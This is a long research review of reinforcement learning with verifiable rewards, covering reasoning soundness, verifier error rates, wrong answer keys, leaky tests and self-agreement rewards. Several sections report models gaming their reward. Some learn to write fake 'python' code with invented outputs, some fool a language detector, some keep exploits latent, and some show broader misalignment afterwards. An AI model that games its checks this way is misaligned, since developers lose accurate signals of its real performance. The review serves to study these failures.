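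The threshold is oddly sensitive to the length of a trace. A trace with one wrong step in four averages 0.75 and fails, but one with one wrong step in five averages exactly 0.8 and passes, as does a ten-step trace with two wrong steps. Advani reports substantial agreement among the judges (a kappa of 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but judges can agree and still be wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B, which Advani considers relatively strong, had the highest rate of flaws. Advani suggests that its longer answers leave more room for error, though length alone shouldn't lower an average. Its rate on GSM8K was 62.7%, about three times what human raters found in the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues for a model trained on its own filtered traces. Some of these flaws are surely real, but the overall rate is probably too high.

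Other work gives reason to distrust language models as judges of reasoning. Guo and colleagues asked several of them to find the flawed solutions in their dataset. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 75.9%, a measure that combines how many of its accusations were right with how many flaws it caught. On the answer-finding problems, a judge that called every solution flawed would have scored about 75%. (The 75.9% also covers proof problems, so the comparison is rough.)

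### Checking written reasoning with a theorem prover

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a task that software can check. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties, then gives four candidate statements, only one of which follows from them. The model has to chain rules together to find it. Because the words are made up and the test puzzles are new, the model can't recall the answers. The puzzles are also built so that each candidate takes similar effort to evaluate.

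The trained model attempted 500 puzzles four times each and got 1,768 of the 2,000 right. A parser extracted every non-hypothetical assertion from the correct attempts, about 89,000 in all, and the prover found that 94.6% followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of the correct attempts, the model's earlier assertions entailed its final answer. The other 10.6% is an upper limit on unsupported answers, because the method can also reject valid arguments that use elimination or skip steps.

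With four options, blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so under the formula an accuracy of 88.4% implies that about 96% of right answers came from sound reasoning. This is reasonably close to the audit's figure of at least 89.4%.

But the same traces would do much worse under the graduate students' standard. The average attempt contained 50.5 assertions, of which 5.4%, or nearly three, were unsupported. If these errors were independent, only about 6% of attempts would have none. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but many answers that count as grounded must still come from traces that contain a mistake. Much of the gap between 49.6% and 89.4% may therefore come from the difference in definitions. The puzzles also suit the method unusually well, since the model had trained on the same kind of puzzle and a complete solution takes only short, explicit steps.

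Ordinary prose is harder to check this way. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, which uses a language model to translate the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A theorem prover then tests whether each step follows from the premises. Because a trace can consist entirely of true statements without proving its conclusion, the system also searches for a set of valid steps that together establish the conclusion.

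GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both answered one true-or-false problem correctly, but only GPT-4o's reasoning was valid. GPT-3.5-Turbo introduced unsupported information in two steps and contradicted the premises in another, and its remaining steps did not establish the conclusion. Across 10,830 responses from ten models, Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models, especially DeepSeek-R1, wrote more coherent arguments than general models with similar accuracy. In checking reasoning steps, MATP's F1 score was more than 42 percentage points higher than those of methods that prompt a language model to do the checking.

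Most of MATP's failures began in translation, which was over 99% accurate on two datasets with simple sentences but less reliable on more natural language. MATP retries a translation if the prover's result for the conclusion differs from the known answer, but this check can miss a mistranslated intermediate step.

### Stronger models and more samples

Stronger models made fewer of these errors on a deliberately hard test. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. When other models answered these questions correctly, their reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were picked to invite unsound shortcuts and the models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about typical problems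 or current models.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic scores, based on answers, with manual checks of the solutions, and found that drawing more samples did not close the gap between them. On AIME problems, general-purpose models used flawed reasoning much more often than specialized mathematical models did. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, often skipped steps or made logical errors.

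### Does outcome reward make reasoning sounder?

Since an outcome reward pays for lucky answers too, it might seem to encourage bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that on average it does the opposite. Let *α* be the probability that a sound rationale reaches the right answer, and keep *s* and *g* as before. The average reward in a large group is *sα* + (1 − *s*)*g*. Subtracting this from each kind's own average and dividing by the standard deviation *σ*, as GRPO does, gives these average advantages:

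$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-g)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha-g)}{\sigma}$$

When sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning (*α* > *g*), the first quantity is positive and the second is negative. Training then makes sound rationales more common, even though the verifier does not check them.

The theorem's weakness is that "unsound" covers kinds of reasoning with different success rates. Suppose that 30% of rationales are sound and always reach the right answer, 10% use a shortcut that works 90% of the time, and 60% are guesses that work 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.51. Sound rationales get an average advantage of +0.98, the shortcut gets +0.78 and guesses get −0.62. The unsound rationales average −0.42, as the theorem requires, but training reinforces the shortcut almost as strongly as sound reasoning. It starts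 to discourage the shortcut only when overall accuracy passes 90%.

Wen and colleagues expect *g* to fall during training, but in this example it would initially rise because shortcuts replace guesses. They acknowledge that training can reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to give right answers. They also acknowledge that the theorem covers the training questions and doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones.

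Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about what RLVR adds. *Pass@K* is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts is right. Yue and colleagues had found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on this measure when *K* is large, and argued that training only makes existing solutions easier to sample. Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a rationale.) They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure at every *K* up to 1,024. The gap was small on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

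They also repeated the training run and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose slowly throughout the run, starting in the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, too, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

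The judge in all these measurements was an 8-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace, reported results under strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some difficult cases by hand. Repeated votes reduce random mistakes but can't remove a bias that all the votes share, for example towards the long, explicit style that RLVR tends to produce. The result is encouraging, but a human audit before and after training would be much stronger evidence.

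Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, are more skeptical. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and used GPT-4o to label errors in its traces. On questions that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its traces had no labelled error, against 0% for the base model. But the base model could only score 0% on these questions, because the measure counts every trace with a wrong answer as incoherent. On questions that both models got right, which is a fairer comparison, the trained model also did better, with up to 96% of its traces error-free. Samineni and colleagues stress that a trace without obvious local errors may still not be a valid argument. GPT-4o was also only 57.8% accurate on human-annotated examples, so the study can't settle the matter.

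A trained model can reason better than its base model and still reason badly much of the time. Mang and colleagues studied a model trained on outcomes alone. Its chance of producing at least one right answer on AIME 2024 kept growing with more attempts, but its chance of producing one with valid reasoning seemed to level off at around 64 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of a right answer with valid reasoning was 26.7%, compared with 62.6% when they trained with a grader that also scored the reasoning. They did not report the base model's figure alongside these, so the result shows how much room for improvement remained after outcome-based training and doesn't contradict the gains that Wen and colleagues measured.

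*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains part of the slow progress. It examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from a common RLVR training set. In responses with the right answer, 18.2% of steps were wrong, and an outcome reward would reinforce them along with the rest. In responses with the wrong answer, 49.9% of steps were correct, and the same reward would penalize them. The training signal for any single step is therefore very noisy, even when the verifier judges every answer correctly.

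Rewarding individual steps causes different failures. The comparison in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used the same 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as Samineni and colleagues. Training on process rewards alone often produced steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted each other.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examined a model's internal activations instead of its text. It followed OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. The study inserted arithmetic errors into the model's reasoning and used probes, small classifiers that read the activations, to see how the model represented them. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 3.3 points, but the internal encoding of the errors did not change. The same probes did detect a strong effect of training at the point where the model produces its output. This suggests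 that RLVR taught this model to choose better outputs without making it better at registering mistakes, though one small model with a modest gain is weak evidence about RLVR in general.

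## How much error in the reward can training tolerate?

Verifiers also make mistakes about the final answer itself. Let *p* be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and let *q* be the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. If *r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̃* is the reward that the verifier actually pays, then a correct response earns 1 − *q* on average and a wrong one earns *p*. One formula covers both cases:

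$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = p + (1-p-q)\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a share *a* of a large group is correct, the average is *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*a*, and the subtraction leaves

$$(1-p-q)\,(r-a)$$

The separate *p* drops out because it appears in every response's expected reward. A perfect verifier would give *r* − *a*, so the errors multiply the training signal by *J* = 1 − *p* − *q*, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. *J* is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

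Gupta and Joshi give error rates that Cai, Wang and colleagues measured for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Verifier | False positives (*p*) | False negatives (*q*) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Training on the language model's verdicts favors correct responses on average, because a correct response has an 84% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 34%. This holds even if the policy solves only 10% of the problems, in which case about 78% of the rewarded responses are wrong.

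GRPO also divides by the standard deviation *σ* of the rewards, which makes false positives more harmful on hard questions. The average advantage of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/*σ*. With the language model as verifier, this gap is 51% of what a perfect verifier would give when the policy is right 50% of the time. It falls to 31% when the policy is right 10% of the time, because accepting many wrong responses makes the rewards more variable. With the rule-based checker, the gap is at least 90% of the perfect verifier's in both cases.

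### What the sign of J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used *J* to predict where training ends up. Let *w* be the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In their simplest model, which has one kind of right response and one kind of wrong one, *w* changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from *J* and the minus sign is positive, so *J* alone sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy drifts without improving, and below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as *J* is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends. At a *J* of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

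To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python programming problems and varied the reward's error rates. Validation accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below. Training has to stop at some point, though, so slower learning results in a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, at a *J* of 0.3 the models in this test scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Dividing by *σ* would make false positives more harmful here, since accuracy was low throughout.

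Training also tolerated a lot of random error in other experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. For some groups of responses to the same exercise, they inverted every reward. With 20% of groups inverted, the validation score stayed within one point of the score without errors (the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8). With 30% inverted, it was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

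How the errors fall within a group also seems to matter. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens with probability *p*, the average signal is multiplied by 1 − 2*p*, which equals *J* when both error rates are *p*. Inverting the rewards of single responses also changes the group's standard deviation. The final score was 0.884 with no errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.883 with whole groups inverted and 0.863 with single responses inverted, though the 0.863 comes from only two runs.

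Some results fit the prediction less well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues in which a Qwen2.5 model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap, using GSM8K and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The gap persisted. The test is not decisive, because it used the extra computation to sample more responses per question, while Rad and colleagues' prediction is about training for more steps.

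Many training setups also penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi point out that, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, this penalty makes the policy settle at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on *J*. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. With such a penalty, longer training alone would not make up for the errors.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. On average, (*r̃* − *p*)/*J* equals the true reward, but dividing by a small *J* magnifies random variation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and uses them to remove the bias. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points with real reward models. The method assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to be accepted and that all correct ones are equally likely to be rejected.

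### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

That assumption often fails. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if it depends only on whether the response is correct. A *systematic* error also depends on the question or on some property of the response, such as its format. Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but the rate of systematic errors can change if the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

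Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect checker and added one type of error at a time. After up to 500 steps of training, they tested the models on 500 new sums:

| Accuracy on new sums | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Trained with a perfect checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
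| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects responses with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo performed noticeably worse with them after the same number of steps. Exploitable false positives did far more damage. With the "python" trigger, Qwen started at 20.6% and ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a perfect checker.

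The models trained with the trigger word "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly solved the sum correctly. Once nearly every response earned the reward, it gave little signal for further improvement. The models trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. For the sum above, where the right answer is 79.637, one response gave about −33.

*J* does not predict this collapse. The "python" verifier accepts every correct answer, so *q* is zero and *J* = 1 − *p* can never be negative. By Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy could stop improving but not fall. But in their formula, training can favor correct responses directly, whereas a language model more easily learns a *style* of response. At the start, ordinary worked solutions were correct, and rewarded, only about a fifth of the time, while responses containing "python" were always rewarded.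 The model shifted to the "python" style, and its accuracy fell.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. They tested 51 three-word triggers, including these four:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
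|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase associated with wrong answers, made the model collapse into repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rewarding a rarer phrase with about the same association did no harm, because the model learned to solve the sums without using it. When the rewarded phrases were associated with right answers, they spread along with good solutions, and accuracy then leveled off.

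The same verifier can therefore be harmless to one model and ruin the training of another. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error of accepting "python" responses had no effect on it. How often the verifier makes the error also matters, since training went almost normally when it accepted such responses only half the time.

A checker's error rate before training can also be a misleading guide to the results of training. One checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and another accepted near misses on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A checker that rejected every answer in English had a false-negative rate close to 100%, yet this only delayed training. Qwen learned to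 answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that misled the language detector.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had leveled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These were deliberately simple errors on a simple task, though the pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. Comparable errors occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier for logic puzzles that checked predicted labels but not the rule behind them, and models trained with it learned to list labels instead of finding rules. Model-based judges can also accept wrong answers because they contain particular words, and a proof checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

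### Wrong answers in the key

An answer key can be wrong even if the program that compares answers with it works perfectly. The same error recurs every time the question is used in training, so it doesn't average out the way it would if rewards were flipped independently at random each time.

Earlier research had suggested that errors in the reward hardly matter, since models seemed to learn almost as well from an answer key in which every answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined that key. Its answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had been marked wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the comparison program had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers,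 and trained the same model on those.

After training on wrong answers, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Accuracy fell in proportion to the share of wrong answers, by 1.5 points on average when 10% were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than it had before training.

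The model learned these wrong answers easily because it already tended to give them. It earned 149% more reward than when trained on correct answers, while its responses became less varied. Majority-vote rewards carry a similar risk because their wrong labels also come from the model's own answers.

*J* is a poor guide here too. When every answer in the key is wrong, the verifier rejects all correct responses, so *J* is negative, and Rad and colleagues' model predicts that accuracy will fall to zero. That may well have happened on the training questions, but on new problems, the model's average accuracy with a single attempt did not fall below the untrained model's. Random numbers in the key did more damage, even though almost no response can match them and *J* is close to zero. The resulting models scored 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained one. (In other experiments, some Qwen models improved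 under rewards assigned at random, so the model's prior habits clearly matter.)

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half of the answer key wrong. None consistently beat plain GRPO, not even a correction for noisy rewards that they supplied with the true error rates. That correction assumes that errors don't depend on the question, but these errors did.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiments because the errors were real and the models were much larger.

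### Training on leaky tests

Test suites for programs have persistent errors, because a suite that misses a bug rewards the same faulty program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on training, preregistering the main measures and thresholds before the training runs.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding programs that passed a set of tests. One arm used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Both arms used the same tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computation, and each had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang then scored all the models with test suites of the larger kind on 292 tasks not used in training.

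| | Original tests compared with larger suite |
|---|---|
| Reward during training | 8.37 points higher |
| Accuracy on held-out tasks | 0.20 points lower |

The leaky tests made the models look much better than they were but had little measurable effect on what the models learned. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the accuracy loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

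A program that passes the original tests and fails the larger suite may still be correct, because the larger suite has faults too, so Zhang checked all 2,821 of these rewarded programs from the leaky arm. About 48% were truly wrong, with a confidence interval of 36% to 61%. The others mostly failed because of bad tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. This analysis was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 69% to 60% to 48% as Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program, but even the lowest estimate means that many programs with real bugs earned a reward.

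Zhang could largely predict where the leaks would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang took those that passed the original tests and measured what share failed the larger suite. This share correlated strongly with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

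Training sometimes reinforced only wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive. Yet the share of false positives did not grow. In most cases, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and the models did not settle on a single trick. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests were selecting mistakes the model already made and that training did not teach it to exploit the tests. In Egashira and colleagues' terms, these errors were systematic but hard to exploit, because there was no simple feature that a model could add to any program to make it pass.

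Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results. The truly wrong share was 45% for one and 63% for the other. Zhang also ran both for 800 steps and again found no growth in false positives, but the test on the smaller model had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

The experiment gives little evidence about larger models, longer training or harder tasks, and Zhang limits the claim to models of this size and runs of this length. Accuracy rose by only about two points in either arm, so the reward had little room to make a difference. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't rule out, would be more than a third of that gain. A more capable model might also find exploits that these models could not.

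### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Zhang could find the inflated reward only by running a second set of tests. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that errors that the verifier accepts cannot in general be detected without some outside information, such as a second set of tests.

The reward can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses and 10% of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are both accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 60% but 30% of accepted responses are now wrong, that figure falls to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that accuracy falls whenever the growing share of errors among accepted responses removes correct responses faster than rising acceptance adds them.

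Moya and colleagues argue that a developer could not tell from the training record alone whether the verifier was accepting wrong responses. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and a record that contains every question, response and reward along with the model's parameters and gradients. They compare a case where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards either way, so training proceeds in the same way and produces the same distribution of records. A test based only on this record would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

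We can know that some accepted responses are wrong without knowing which ones. Suppose that the verifier accepts both 12 and 15 as answers to a question with only one correct answer. Making 15 less likely reduces errors if 12 is correct, but reduces correct answers if 15 is correct. The record of accepted responses is the same in both cases. Moya and colleagues use this kind of swap to prove that no method based on this record alone can guarantee fewer errors without also risking correct responses.

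The proofs cover the worst case, in which a developer knows nothing about correctness apart from the verifier's verdicts. People usually know more. Anyone who read the "python" responses would have seen that the model was inventing its results. But that reader would be using information about correctness that the reward does not contain, and such judgments become harder to make as the problems get harder.

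Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct, and use the results to adjust training. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy fell while the verifier's reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the push towards errors from the verifier's reward.

### When learned exploitation spreads

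Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to exploit their reward went on to show broader misalignment, acting against their developers' intentions in other ways. Zhang suggests that this depends on whether the model treats the exploit as cheating. A program that happens to pass weak tests looks like an honest attempt, so the leaky-tests experiment is not evidence for or against the finding.

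A model may also retain an exploit after training stops rewarding it. Zhang describes a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which models exploited the reward only 3% of the time in a run with an accurate reward, but kept the ability to do so. A low rate of visible exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a model has unlearned the behavior.

Models can also pick up reward exploitation from training data. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models were trained before reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained exploitation. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four exploited it little or not at all. Without the traces, two of eight models learned to exploit the reward, but their true performance leveled off instead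 of collapsing. When the researchers kept only traces that had earned the true reward, the inherited exploitation disappeared.

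## Can a model's agreement with itself replace an outside check?

People have to write an answer key, and for new or very hard questions there may be none. Rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, which He and colleagues call *intrinsic rewards*, do not need an answer key.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewarded agreement. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, though without their answers. For each question, the procedure is:

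1. Sample 64 responses and extract the final answer from each.
2. Treat the most frequent answer as correct.
3. Take 32 of the responses, and give a reward of 1 to those with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model with GRPO, and hold a new vote on new responses when the question comes up again.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among its own answers raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2% and its average over four benchmarks from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it got slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, training on the true answers to the same questions did only a little better than training on votes. The trained model's average response was right more often than a vote among 64 responses from the original model, so training did more than teach the model to reproduce its original votes.

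The gains also carry over to questions outside the training set. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) used the same reward but trained only about 100,000 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on 4,500 held-out MATH problems rose from 46.3% to 70.9%.

Confidence rewards need only one response. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, and *negative entropy* measures how concentrated they are:

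$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) \qquad\qquad \text{negative entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, *pₜ* is the model's distribution over possible tokens *v* at position *t*, *U* is the uniform distribution, and *D*ₖₗ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0 on self-certainty and −0.69 on negative entropy. A 90–10 split would score higher on both, at 0.51 and −0.33. Neither formula involves a final answer, so both also apply to tasks without a short answer to vote on.

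Voting generally works better where both are possible. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, compared them on four mathematics benchmarks, using a method called Intuitor for self-certainty:

| Average accuracy | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

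### Right rewards from wrong labels

This is the AIME run mentioned earlier, in which 92% of the initial rewards were correct although only 37% of the majority answers were. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong answer correctly gets zero reward because it differs from a wrong majority answer. Lucky hits were common because the model's wrong answers were very scattered at this stage, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of all responses.

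The 92% makes the signal look better than it was. The model got about 13% of the questions right, so giving every response a zero would have been correct about 87% of the time. On questions where the vote picks a wrong answer, *J* is negative, so a theory that treats each question separately would predict that the model gets worse at them.

Taking more samples doesn't necessarily make a majority vote more accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish bad luck in sampling, which more samples reduce, from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the correct one 40% of the time. A majority vote of nine samples is then right 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 is right about 5% of the time. A strong majority for a wrong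 answer looks as reliable as one for a right answer, and Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that the two generally can't be told apart without outside supervision.

### Sharpening and collapse

The main argument against intrinsic rewards is that they only *sharpen* what the model already believes. He and colleagues derive this for a vote on one question. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and suppose that training also penalizes moving away from the current policy, with strength *λ*. If training ran to its optimum under that reward, the new probability *p′* would satisfy

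$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *e*^(1/*λ*) is 2, an answer that starts with a probability of 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. A real update covers only part of each step, but as long as the vote keeps choosing the same answer, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct.

In one test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the model just became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

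On a large training set, sharpening eventually ruins the model. When He and colleagues trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 mathematics problems, it improved at first and then declined as described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues tuned five intrinsic rewards separately and found that performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Sampling more responses per question made the model collapse sooner. With 32 responses it collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it lasted a full pass.

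The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with self-certainty and majority voting.

Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses elsewhere, including a majority-vote run in which accuracy on the sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Average accuracy can also miss the damage. In a study of three models, training left them unable to solve 21.6% of the problems they had solved before and able to solve only 0.7% new ones, yet single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Presumably the models became more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

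Collapse is less likely with small training sets. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, and consistent collapse with 512 or more. This helps explain TTRL's success on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and the easier AMC 2023, an improvement that sharpening on one question at a time can't explain.

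He and colleagues also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. The time to collapse can therefore help predict a model's gains from RLVR. Measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on every model, and it needs no answer key.

### How wrong votes can cancel

The best argument for intrinsic rewards starts from how training combines questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that GRPO adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and then updates one shared set of parameters. In the three models where they measured this, with batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question,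 and it matters only if the errors from many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

When the majority answer is correct, the vote and the answer key produce the same gradient. The two batch updates differ only because of questions where the majority is wrong, and the vote-based update can be written as

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_{\perp}$$

The *shrinkage*, *β*, is the share of the true-label update that is missing from the vote-based update. The *misdirection*, *E*⊥, is the part of the vote-based update at right angles to the true-label update. Shrinkage mostly acts like a lower learning rate, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

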